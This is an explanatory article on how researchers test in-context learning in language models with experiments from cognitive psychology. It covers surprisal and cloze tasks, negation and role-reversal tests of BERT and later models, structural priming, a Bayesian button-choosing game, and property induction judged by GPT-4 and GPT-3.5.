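# Testing in-context learning in language models with experiments from cognitive psychology

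## In-context learning and the logic of testing a model like a participant

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior caused by the text in its prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Psychologists and computer scientists study it by giving models tasks that psychologists designed for adults and children, such as finishing sentences, working out which objects set off a machine, and choosing between gambles. The pattern of a model's mistakes usually matters more than its score. If a model goes wrong where people do, that is some evidence that it learns in a similar way, though how much evidence is a hard question.

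A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple numerical operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", as Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the weights, using enormous amounts of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

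Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a prompt that shows in-context learning at its simplest:

hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->

The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, yet a capable model continues it with "au revoir". If the prompt were only "goodbye->", there would be little reason to expect French. The two solved lines change the model's behaviour, but only while the model is using this prompt.

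*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the term "in-context learning" standard. The paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and compared prompts containing only an instruction ("zero-shot"), an instruction and one solved example ("one-shot"), and as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with no weight updates. The paper left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Lampinen and Chan's group use the term more widely, for any use of earlier text that improves later predictions, including following an instruction or working out what "it" refers to. This wider sense suits psychological experiments better, since most of them give the model instructions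 and observations rather than a list of solved examples.

In-weights learning is a change in behaviour that training stores in the parameters. A model can behave quite differently depending on whether it learns the same facts this way or from its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash (trained it further) on a small set of descriptions of invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington" and the film she directed. The name always came before the description. They then gave the model the description and tested for the name. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, but when the model had the whole training set in its prompt instead, it was right almost every time. The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, and fine-tuning did produce some reversals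 when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. In-weights learning can also overwrite in-context learning, as it did in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) when the experimenters made language models memorise more.

### Why study behaviour at all

Engineers know a model's training algorithm because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the procedure by which the trained model learns from a prompt. Some researchers look for that procedure in the model's weights. But the companies behind many leading models keep the weights private, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, so behaviour is often the only evidence outsiders have. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Psychology* that even when the weights are available, the behaviour of large models is often too complex to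 predict from what anyone currently understands about how they work internally.

A better argument than these practical ones is that behaviour can discriminate between explanations if the task is good enough. Hagendorff and colleagues reason that if a system has some property X, we should see behaviour Y, and otherwise behaviour Z. The hard part is finding a task where Y and Z differ and designing controls that rule out other explanations for Y.

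Ku and colleagues describe a case that shows the benefit of this approach. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. If it were stepping through the list and adding one each time, it should not do so much worse at 29 than at 30. The gap is what we would expect if it favoured numbers that are common in written text, since 30 presumably appears far more often than 29. Average accuracy over all lists would have hidden this difference.

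Correct answers can also mislead researchers about how a model chose them. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two options, and one player wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. When the prizes are symmetric, the unexploitable strategy is to pick at random, with equal odds for each option. Averaged over all prompts, the models playing the matching side did pick each option about half the time, but this even split came from the prompt design. Foster had put each option first in half of the prompts, and Gemma 4 picked the first option in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

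Failures also need careful interpretation. People who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong, so psychologists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they did this time). Similarly, a model that fails a task under one wording may succeed under another.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built a game with four buttons, A to D. Each press gives red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time and the other three give red half the time. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the biased button. Some buttons become unavailable at random from round to round. The presses earn no points, but the final answer wins or loses 100.

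To judge anyone's answer we need to know what the evidence supports, and the tool for this is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Dividing by the total over all hypotheses gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

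posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood under h) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

With four buttons and no evidence, the prior probability that A is the biased one is 1/4. If the player presses A and sees red, that result had probability 0.9 if A is biased and 0.5 if another button is. The posterior for A is (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.225 ÷ 0.6, or 37.5%. If the press had shown green, the same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.9 would give 6.25%. A green is therefore much stronger evidence against a button than a red is for it. The game is informative because this difference isn't obvious to someone who only tallies reds.

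The prompt gives the models the rules in words and ends each round by asking for exactly one letter. Any other answer counts as invalid. Each round then adds a line to the text recording the letter and the colour, so everything a model learns about the buttons is in its context. For comparison, 46 people each played 100 games on a screen with the same instructions. Only the models could choose an unavailable button, so the rates of invalid answers are not comparable.

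In one sample game, counting reds and applying Bayes' rule lead to different answers. After 15 presses, C had given five reds in seven and A three in four, while B and D had each given one in two. A player who counts reds will answer C, but Bayes' rule gives A a probability of about 44% and C about 29%, because C had a second green. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered C on its low reasoning setting. On the high setting, it listed every press and answered A, which was correct. But it compared proportions of red (75% against 71%), which is not Bayes' rule either. Four reds in five presses are better evidence than one red in one press, even though the proportion is lower. Since proportions and Bayes' rule both favor A in this game, other games would be needed to tell them apart.

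Across all games, people found the biased button about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 67.8% for a perfect player. The best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well as people. Guiomar and colleagues split the shortfall from perfect play into two parts by keeping each player's presses but replacing the final answer with the one Bayes' rule favours. The improvement in score measures the loss from drawing bad conclusions, and the remaining gap measures the loss from pressing the wrong buttons. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their presses and 5.8 through their conclusions, while GPT-5 mini lost 4.1 through its presses and 1.2 through its conclusions.

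The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. If people and the model pressed equally well, the labels "human" and "model" should be interchangeable between games. They reshuffled the labels 100,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. This happened in about 2.4% of shuffles for presses and in fewer than one in 10,000 for conclusions. A single result at 2.4% would be weak evidence after so many comparisons, but every model tested had a larger loss from presses than the human average, and the gap was statistically significant in all but one condition. The human figure averages 46 people who differed a good deal from one another, so it does not describe a typical person.

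### Getting an answer out of a model

In a forced-choice test, the model picks from listed options, often by replying with a single letter, or gives a number on a scale. Researchers can ask people the same question word for word. For instance, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, asked both people and models to rate on a six-point scale which of two arguments was stronger. A weakness of this format is that the labels and order of the options can drive the choice, as they did in Foster's game.

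A researcher can also read the probability that the model assigns to a given word or sentence instead of asking it a question. Psycholinguists usually report this as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2, a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word that is certain has a surprisal of 0. Probabilities show how close the second most likely answer was to the first, which a single reply cannot show. But many providers withhold them. Of the 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), only seven returned probabilities, so the main scores came from asking each question 30 times. Han and colleagues had probabilities for GPT-3 but only written choices for GPT-4, so they compared graded scores with discrete ones.

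The last method is to let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. This constrains the model least but takes the most work. Asking the model to end with a fixed sentence, as Foster did, reduces that work by letting a program find the choice.

These methods can give different results for the same model. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied several of them to the same questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal language, with four models. Scoring the probability of the option labels worked best for three of the models, while free text worked best for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. A researcher who tries several methods and reports only one can therefore make a model look more or less human without falsifying anything.

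The temperature setting also matters because it controls how strongly the program favors probable tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 makes this 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 makes it 67% and 33%. At a temperature of zero, the program in principle always picks the most probable token, but commercial models still vary a little, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). Repeated runs at a higher temperature give a spread of answers, but thirty runs of one model are thirty draws from one distribution, and researchers should not treat them as thirty participants.

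A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Developers often add training on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that this can make a model's word probabilities less trustworthy while improving its written answers.

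A reasoning model has had further training to write a long chain of thought, or intermediate text, before it answers. In the button game, extended reasoning cut the loss from bad conclusions by an average of 10.9 points across eight models, but the loss from bad presses by only 3.0. The same model can therefore behave like two different participants with reasoning on and off. Experimenters often cannot see the difference directly in commercial models because providers return summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, as Foster notes of the three he queried.

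### Where the experiments came from

The programme began in linguistics. Around 2019 and 2020, Futrell, Wilcox and others (cited by Tsvilodub and colleagues) treated neural networks as psycholinguistic subjects and measured the probabilities they assigned to words in carefully built sentences. GPT-3 made it possible to put a whole laboratory task into a prompt, and researchers began doing so in 2022. Binz and Schulz were among the first, testing GPT-3 on classic decision problems. Hagendorff and colleagues later named the approach "machine psychology".

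Most of the published experiments tested models older than those of late 2026. Even the newest models in the button game date from 2025, and many of the best-known results concern GPT-3 or GPT-4. The findings do not reliably carry over to newer models. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases were frequent in one generation of models but had largely disappeared in the next, perhaps because the newer models reasoned better or because the test questions had leaked into their training text. Each result therefore describes only the models named with it. Some results can no longer be repeated, because OpenAI has switched off two of the four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues compared.

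## Sentence completion tests from psycholinguistics

Language models can complete sentences without instructions, so they can take a test that psychologists have given people for decades. In a cloze task, people read a sentence with a word missing and write down the word they expect. The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who choose it, so if 74 out of 100 people write "lipstick", its cloze probability is 0.74. There is usually no time limit, so people can use all the information in the sentence.

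The N400, a much faster measure, is a dip in voltage that electrodes on the scalp record about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The dip is bigger when the word fits badly with what came before. Words with higher cloze probability usually produce a smaller N400. But the brain is slow to use some kinds of information, so a word that almost nobody would choose in a cloze task can still produce a fairly small N400. These cases are useful for testing models because they tend to occur where a loose association between words suggests the wrong answer.

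### How surprisal replaces the human answer

Researchers testing a model take the probability it computes for a word and usually convert it to surprisal. A single surprisal is hard to interpret, since a word that fits the sentence may have a low probability just because it is rare. Researchers therefore compare two endings of the same sentence, or the same ending after two different beginnings, and keep everything else the same. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair.

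Take "A robin is a", with "bird" and "tree" as the two endings. Suppose a model gives "bird" a probability of 1/4 and "tree" a probability of 1/1024 (these numbers are invented). The surprisals are:

bird: −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits
tree: −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits

The 8-bit difference means that "bird" is 2⁸, or 256, times as probable as "tree". If the beginning changes to "A robin is not a", the probability of "bird" might fall to 1/8 and that of "tree" rise to 1/256. The surprisals would then be 3 bits and 8 bits. "Tree" is now the true ending, but "bird" is still more probable, so the model gets the item wrong. However, the gap shrank from 8 bits to 5, so "not" had some effect. A researcher who only checks which ending is more probable will report a failure and miss the model's response to negation. The same subtraction works for many other contrasts, including the COMPS sentence pairs about inherited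 properties.

### Ettinger's tests of BERT

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) is the best-known early use of this method to test meaning rather than grammar. BERT, a 2018 Google model, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Ettinger hid the last word of each sentence, so all the useful text came before it. The sentences came from three human experiments in which the N400 did not match people's considered answers.

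The first experiment, by Federmeier and Kutas, tests commonsense inference. In one item, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing something. People say "lipstick". Almost nobody says "mascara" or "bracelet", but the N400 shows some expectation of "mascara", which is in the same category as lipstick. The larger of two BERT versions gave the expected word a higher probability than both alternatives in 79.4% of items, but the gap exceeded one percentage point in only 58.8%. The expected word was among BERT's top five guesses about half the time. In another item, snow has trapped the family car and a father hands his son something. BERT's guesses were "note", "letter", "gun", "blanket" and "newspaper".

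The second experiment, by Chow and colleagues, swaps who does what to whom. "Served" is a good ending for "which customer the waitress had" and a poor one for "which waitress the customer had". People's cloze answers differ clearly between the two contexts, but the N400 to "served" is about the same. The larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the context where it fits for 86.4% of items, and by more than one percentage point for 43.2%.

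The third set tests negation and comes from a 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues, who found that the N400 was smaller for "bird" than for "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Both versions of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones. For the larger version, the three most likely endings of "A daisy is a" were "daisy", "rose" and "flower", and they remained the top three when "not" was added.

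BERT did better on negative sentences that someone might actually say, such as one about smokers finding that quitting isn't very easy. The larger version chose the true ending for all of these sentences. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training text, which would mean BERT had learned particular sentences rather than the meaning of "not".

BERT's errors on the robin sentences match the human N400 but differ from the answers people give when they have time to think. Whether the errors count as human-like therefore depends on which human measure is used, and even the errors that match the N400 could have a different cause from the human response.

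### What later models do with "not" and with reversed roles

Ettinger's sets are small. The simple negation set has 18 subject nouns, and in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) estimated that it had about a 1% chance of detecting the difference between the two best models. They expanded the negation and role-reversal sets to about 1,500 sentences each, using a template for one version and GPT-3 for the others, and removed GPT-3's bad sentences by hand. Adding "not" changed the larger BERT's top answer in 33% of the original pairs and in 40% to 54% of the new ones. It always changed GPT-3's answer. The test is lenient because the new answer doesn't have to be true.

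GPT-3 did poorly on the role sentences it had written, with the intended verb among its five most likely words only 24.6% of the time. But people who completed a sample of these sentences gave the intended verb only 10% of the time, because many verbs fit. A low score on these sentences is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can follow who did what.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both scores from the robin example to test negation. They gave six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its affirmative version. Without the negation, the models gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one in 92% to 97% of cases. With it, this fell to between 45% and 58%, about chance. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds in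 the right direction.

The researchers traced many of the errors to attention, the part of the network that moves information between word positions. Attention in the later layers raised the probability of words associated with the rejected category, such as "frog". When they disabled attention from a well-chosen layer onward, Llama's accuracy on negative prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. The models therefore do respond to "not", but a simpler association often outweighs that response, so calling them "insensitive to negation" is too strong.

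Recent commercial models make a similar mistake when they answer questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across all eight models. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right type, such as another city.

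Among the open-weight models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. This is odd if the model uses that answer to work out what to exclude, since greater confidence should make the exclusion easier. Yoon and colleagues found that, inside the models, negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, so a model can still repeat an original answer that has enough support. The strangeness of the questions may also contribute, since a model that treated the "not" as a typing error would also answer "Madrid". The percentages are not comparable with Ettinger's, because BERT had to rank two given endings and these models could give any answer.

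Role reversal has been a better test of whether a human-like error has a human-like cause. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared three ways of making a sentence implausible. The first swaps the two nouns, as with the waitress and the customer. The second changes the verb form, so that a meal "was devouring" instead of "was devoured". The third replaces a noun, so that an author hires "readers" instead of an "illustrator". The first two change who does what to whom, but in people only the third has much effect on the N400.

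In all seven models, changing the verb form affected surprisal more than swapping the nouns or replacing one. Changing the verb form and swapping the nouns both alter the roles, so both should have had small effects if the models were slow to use role information in the way people are. Only the noun swap fit this pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model, whose surprisal hardly changed when the nouns swapped places but rose when a noun was replaced. Lee and colleagues think the models relied on cues in particular words, such as the difference between "-ed" and "-ing". All seven models date from 2018 or 2019, so the result may not hold for current ones. People do notice the swapped nouns, but slightly later, in a brain response called the P600. According to *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024), GPT-2 tends to underestimate how surprising these swaps are.

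### Learning a sentence form from the prompt

Most of these items measure what a model learned in training, since the prompt is a single sentence with nothing new in it. To study in-context learning, an experimenter has to put something in the prompt that should change later completions. An invented word is the obvious choice. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model used the word in a plausible sentence. But they showed only a handful of such cases and had no control condition. The experiments on sentence structure are much better.

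English has two common ways to describe giving. "Alice gave Bob a book" is the double-object form, and "Alice gave a book to Bob" is the prepositional form. People who have just read or heard one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even with different words. This effect is called structural priming, and the first sentence is called the prime. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) reported a similar effect in models with fixed weights. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) treats structural priming as a simple form of in-context learning, in which the prime is the demonstration and the task is to produce another sentence like it.

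Psychologists have two main explanations of priming in people, and both may be true. One is that a structure stays active in memory for a short time after use. The other is that people constantly predict what they will read or hear and adjust their expectations after each error. Only the second predicts that a surprising prime will have a larger effect. Suppose a learner expects the prepositional form 20% of the time and the double-object form 80% of the time, and each sentence moves the expectation for its form a tenth of the way to 100%. A prepositional sentence then raises the learner's expectation of that form by 8 points, to 28%, while a double-object sentence raises the expectation of its form by only 2 points, to 82%. People show this pattern, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect.

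*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) looks for the effect in models using 92,400 pairs of sentences. For example, the prime "A doctor brought a chief a plate" might be followed by the target "The secretary drew the card for the band". The two sentences in a pair never share a word, so a model can't do well by repeating the prime's vocabulary. Each pair has four versions, because the prime and the target can each take either form.

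The researchers then measured how strongly each of 22 verbs leans toward one form in each model. They took sentences with that verb, computed the probability of both versions, and averaged this ratio:

bias toward the prepositional form = P(prepositional) ÷ (P(prepositional) + P(double-object))

A double-object prime is more surprising when its verb scores high on this scale, so it should affect the target more.

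They ran the experiment in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the model on the prime alone and then measured the probability of the target. Fine-tuning corrects errors by design, so this showed the effect when error correction is certainly happening. In the other, they kept the weights fixed and put the prime before the target in the prompt. The seven models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 85 million parameters, to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The inverse frequency effect appeared in the fine-tuned models and, to varying degrees, when the prime was only in the prompt, where it was stronger in the larger models.

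The paper concludes that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. The design is good because it tests a prediction on which the two explanations differ. But the conclusion depends on a premise from psycholinguistics, which the paper states as an assumption, that only error correction can produce the effect. The larger models also differed from the smaller ones in their training data, so size may not be the reason they showed a stronger effect.

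The same three linguists later looked for the error signal itself in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026). They recorded the internal activity that primes produced in Llama models and averaged it. Adding this average to the model while it processed a target with no prime caused priming. When they edited the activity to reverse each verb's bias, the relation between bias and priming also reversed, which shows that the model uses this information. The activity also contained information about how unexpected the prime was, but adding it did not by itself make surprising primes more effective, so the evidence for error correction is still mainly behavioural.

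The results above all concern the probabilities of sentences that the experimenters wrote. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) instead had seven models complete sentences. Each model saw a prime followed by a beginning such as "The student sent the", and a classifier labelled the structure of the completion. Every model produced each form more often after a prime of that form than after no prime, an unrelated structure or the opposite form. Completions that copied the structure also reused more of the prime's words, so it is hard to separate repeated structure from repeated words in generated text. Priming from one language to another helps separate them because the words mostly differ. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, take this cross-language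 priming as evidence that models represent structure apart from particular words.

### Reading probabilities or asking the model

A researcher can measure the probabilities a model assigns to the words in a sentence, or ask the model about the sentence in a prompt. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tests whether the two methods give the same result. For example, we can check whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or we can quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same answer.

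They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three from the GPT-3 family on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two endings, judging whether one sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared reading the model's probabilities directly with asking it a question, worded in three ways. The direct method did at least as well in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. The methods generally agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models that performed above chance also did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one alone.

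A model can therefore give "Every child have studied" a lower probability than the correct version and still say, when asked, that the incorrect sentence is good. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt cannot show that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. Linguists had already used prompts to conclude that GPT-3 and ChatGPT lacked some grammatical knowledge. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance.

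Probabilities may be a poor guide to what a model knows about grammar, because a sentence can be improbable for many reasons. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares ungrammatical sentences with ones that are merely rare, odd or nonsensical (someone drinks a laptop). The ungrammatical sentences did not reliably stand out in surprisal. Asking models questions can also reveal expectations that surprisal misses. When a story is about someone who never does things the expected way, people come to expect unusual details instead of typical ones. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) found no such reversal in models' surprisal, but did find it in most of the contexts tested when the models had to draw inferences afterwards.

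The choice of measure should depend on the research question. Surprisal is the natural counterpart of the N400 and reading times, since all three concern how expected a word is. For grammar, researchers usually compare the probabilities of two whole sentences that differ in one feature, as *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) does in many languages, though they still disagree about the best method for instruction-tuned models. To test whether a model can make a judgement and report it, researchers have to ask it directly, but its answers may not follow the probabilities. For "if" sentences, *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two.

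Researchers often can't get word probabilities from commercial models. OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Researchers can still collect many completions and count them, which is very close to a cloze task. At a temperature of 1, a word with a probability of 1/4 will turn up about 25 times in 100 completions. But "tree" in the robin example had a probability of 1/1024, so about 38% of samples of 1,000 completions would not contain it. Counting therefore works for priming and repeated answers, where the outcomes are common, but works poorly for comparing two unlikely endings.

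A chat model also needs an instruction to complete the sentence, so its answers partly reflect how it handles the instruction. Researchers can run the same items on an open-weight model and compare the counts with the actual probabilities to see whether the demands of the task are hiding an ability.

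## Property induction: how models extend a new property from one category to another

A property induction task, unlike most sentence completion tests, puts a new fact in the prompt and measures how far the model extends it to other categories. For example, people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones think that sparrows probably have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists call the given fact the premise and the claim about the other category the conclusion, which together form an argument. The premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion, so people and models judge how strong the argument is.

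The property in these tasks is usually blank, that is, invented or unfamiliar. If the premise said that robins can fly, a person could answer from memory that sparrows fly and ignore the robins. If it said that robins have sesamoid bones, most people would have to rely on what they know about robins and sparrows, because few know which animals have these bones. A language model may well have read about sesamoid bones, which is a good reason to write "property P" instead.

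### What people do

Daniel Osherson and colleagues described the main human findings in *Category-based induction* (1990). The table gives an example of each, where the arrow means "have property P, therefore so do".

| Finding | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins, blue jays → sparrows | robins, blue jays → geese |
| Typicality | robins → all birds | penguins → all birds |
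| Specificity | blue jays, falcons → all birds | blue jays, falcons → all animals |
| Monotonicity | sparrows, eagles, hawks → all birds | sparrows, eagles → all birds |
| Diversity | hippos, hamsters → all mammals | hippos, rhinos → all mammals |
| Non-monotonicity | flies → bees | flies, orangutans → bees |
| Asymmetry | mice → bats | bats → mice |
| Inclusion fallacy | robins → all birds | robins → ostriches |

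Monotonicity means that an extra premise makes an argument stronger, and non-monotonicity is the exception, where the extra premise makes it weaker. Non-monotonicity tends to occur when the new premise is about a different kind of thing, such as an orangutan when the other premises are about insects. Asymmetry can't come from similarity alone, because mice are as similar to bats as bats are to mice. The inclusion fallacy is a mistake because if all birds have a property, then ostriches have it, so the claim about ostriches can't be less probable than the claim about all birds.

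General arguments are about a whole category, such as "all birds", and specific arguments are about one kind of thing, such as bees. Monotonicity, diversity and non-monotonicity occur in both forms, and the difference matters for GPT-4.

### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues also proposed a formula that accounts for all of these findings:

strength = a × similarity + (1 − a) × coverage

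The similarity term is the similarity between the conclusion and its closest premise. To compute coverage, we take the smallest category that contains all the premises and the conclusion, find the most similar premise for each member of that category, and average those similarities. Coverage is high when every member resembles at least one premise. The weight a lies between 0 and 1.

Take the argument from flies to bees, with invented values and a = 0.5. Suppose the similarity of flies to bees is 0.8. The smallest category containing both is insects, and flies cover the insects at 0.6:

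flies → bees: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

An orangutan is less like a bee than a fly is, so adding it leaves the similarity at 0.8. But the smallest category is now animals, which include fish, birds and snakes that resemble neither premise. If coverage drops to 0.3, the argument becomes weaker:

flies, orangutans → bees: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The same formula produces the inclusion fallacy. The score for a general argument is its coverage, so if robins cover the birds at 0.6, the argument from robins to all birds scores 0.6. If the similarity between robins and ostriches is only 0.2, the argument from robins to ostriches scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The formula predicts asymmetry because mice are more typical mammals than bats and therefore cover the mammals better. It predicts the diversity effect because most animals that resemble a rhino also resemble a hippo, so adding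 a rhino to a hippo increases coverage little, while adding a hamster extends it to small mammals.

In this model, an extra premise can weaken an argument only by widening the category. If the category stays the same, each member either keeps its closest premise or gains a closer one, so the score can't fall.

### Comparing pairs of arguments

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022) first gave this task to GPT-3, in *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*. GPT-3 resembled people on the findings that depend mostly on similarity, but not on those that require more understanding of why categories might share a property. The researchers doubted that a larger model would change this.

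*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, a later study by Han and colleagues, is much bigger and includes GPT-4. They used 24 categories from each of three domains (mammals, birds and vehicles). For each finding, they generated thousands of candidate pairs, each with one argument that should be stronger than the other. They kept the 24 pairs per domain for which the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest difference, except for specificity and non-monotonicity, where they lacked similarity ratings for all the categories involved and sampled 24 pairs at random. Counting the general and specific forms separately gives 11 findings, and so 11 × 3 × 24 = 792 pairs. Most pairs were therefore clear cases according to the theory, which should have made the findings easier to reproduce.

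The researchers recruited 120 people online and excluded 10 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 110 judged 66 pairs on a six-point scale, from "Argument A is much stronger" to "Argument B is much stronger", so about nine people judged each pair.

Han and colleagues wrote several versions of each part of GPT-4's prompt, giving 288 possible combinations. Running them all would have cost too much, so they tried four and reported the results from the best one. In that prompt, they told GPT-4 that it was an expert on living things (or objects, for the vehicles) and asked it to write down its reasoning before choosing. The human participants got neither instruction. Because the reported results come from the best of four prompts, GPT-4's failures are more informative than its successes.

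The other model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Han and colleagues did not search separately for a good prompt for it, so the comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair.

For each finding and domain, they counted how often the choices went the predicted way and applied a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. If a model judges 24 pairs, the split must be at least 18 to 6 to be significant. The table shows in how many of the three domains each group significantly favoured the predicted argument. "Reversed" means the group significantly favoured the other argument.

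| Finding | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Typicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Specificity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Monotonicity, general | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Monotonicity, specific | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity, general | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity, specific | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, general | 3 | 2 | 0 (1 reversed) |
| Non-monotonicity, specific | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) | 0 |
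| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 |

GPT-4 matched people on similarity, typicality and specificity in every domain. This is a big change from GPT-3.5 and goes against the 2022 prediction about larger models. However, GPT-4 was also trained differently, so its size may not explain the change.

### Why GPT-3.5 did so badly

GPT-3.5's row of zeros is surprising because the 2022 study had found similarity, typicality and specificity effects. The results differed because the two studies handled argument order differently. In 2022, Han's group gave the model each pair of arguments in both orders and combined the answers. The later study presented each pair in only one order, and GPT-3.5 often seemed to choose an argument by its position.

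Averaging over both orders can reveal a weak preference that position would otherwise hide. Suppose a model gives an argument 3 extra points for coming first and 0.5 for being stronger. It will always choose the first argument, but averaging its scores over both orders cancels the 3 points, and the stronger argument wins by 0.5. So both studies can be right if GPT-3.5 had some information about which argument was stronger but rarely used it enough to change its choice.

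GPT-3.5's ratings also tended to fall at the two ends of the scale, while people's stayed near the middle. Its explanations didn't help, since in the sample responses that Han and colleagues printed, it usually gave its choice before its reasoning, so the reasoning can't have influenced the choice. When comparing robins with penguins as evidence about all birds, it chose robins and then argued that penguins were the stronger evidence.

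### Where GPT-4 differs from people

GPT-4 errs most clearly on specific non-monotonic arguments. It preferred the argument with the extra premise in all three domains, while people preferred the one without it in two domains and showed no significant preference in the third. When asked about flies, orangutans and bees, GPT-4 explained that bees are more likely to have the property if two different animals have it.

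GPT-4 seems to follow a simple rule that more premises make a stronger argument. The same rule would explain why it did so well on monotonicity, including the specific form, where people showed the effect only for birds. Without the non-monotonic pairs, a researcher might have concluded that GPT-4 evaluated the evidence as people do, when it may only have been counting premises.

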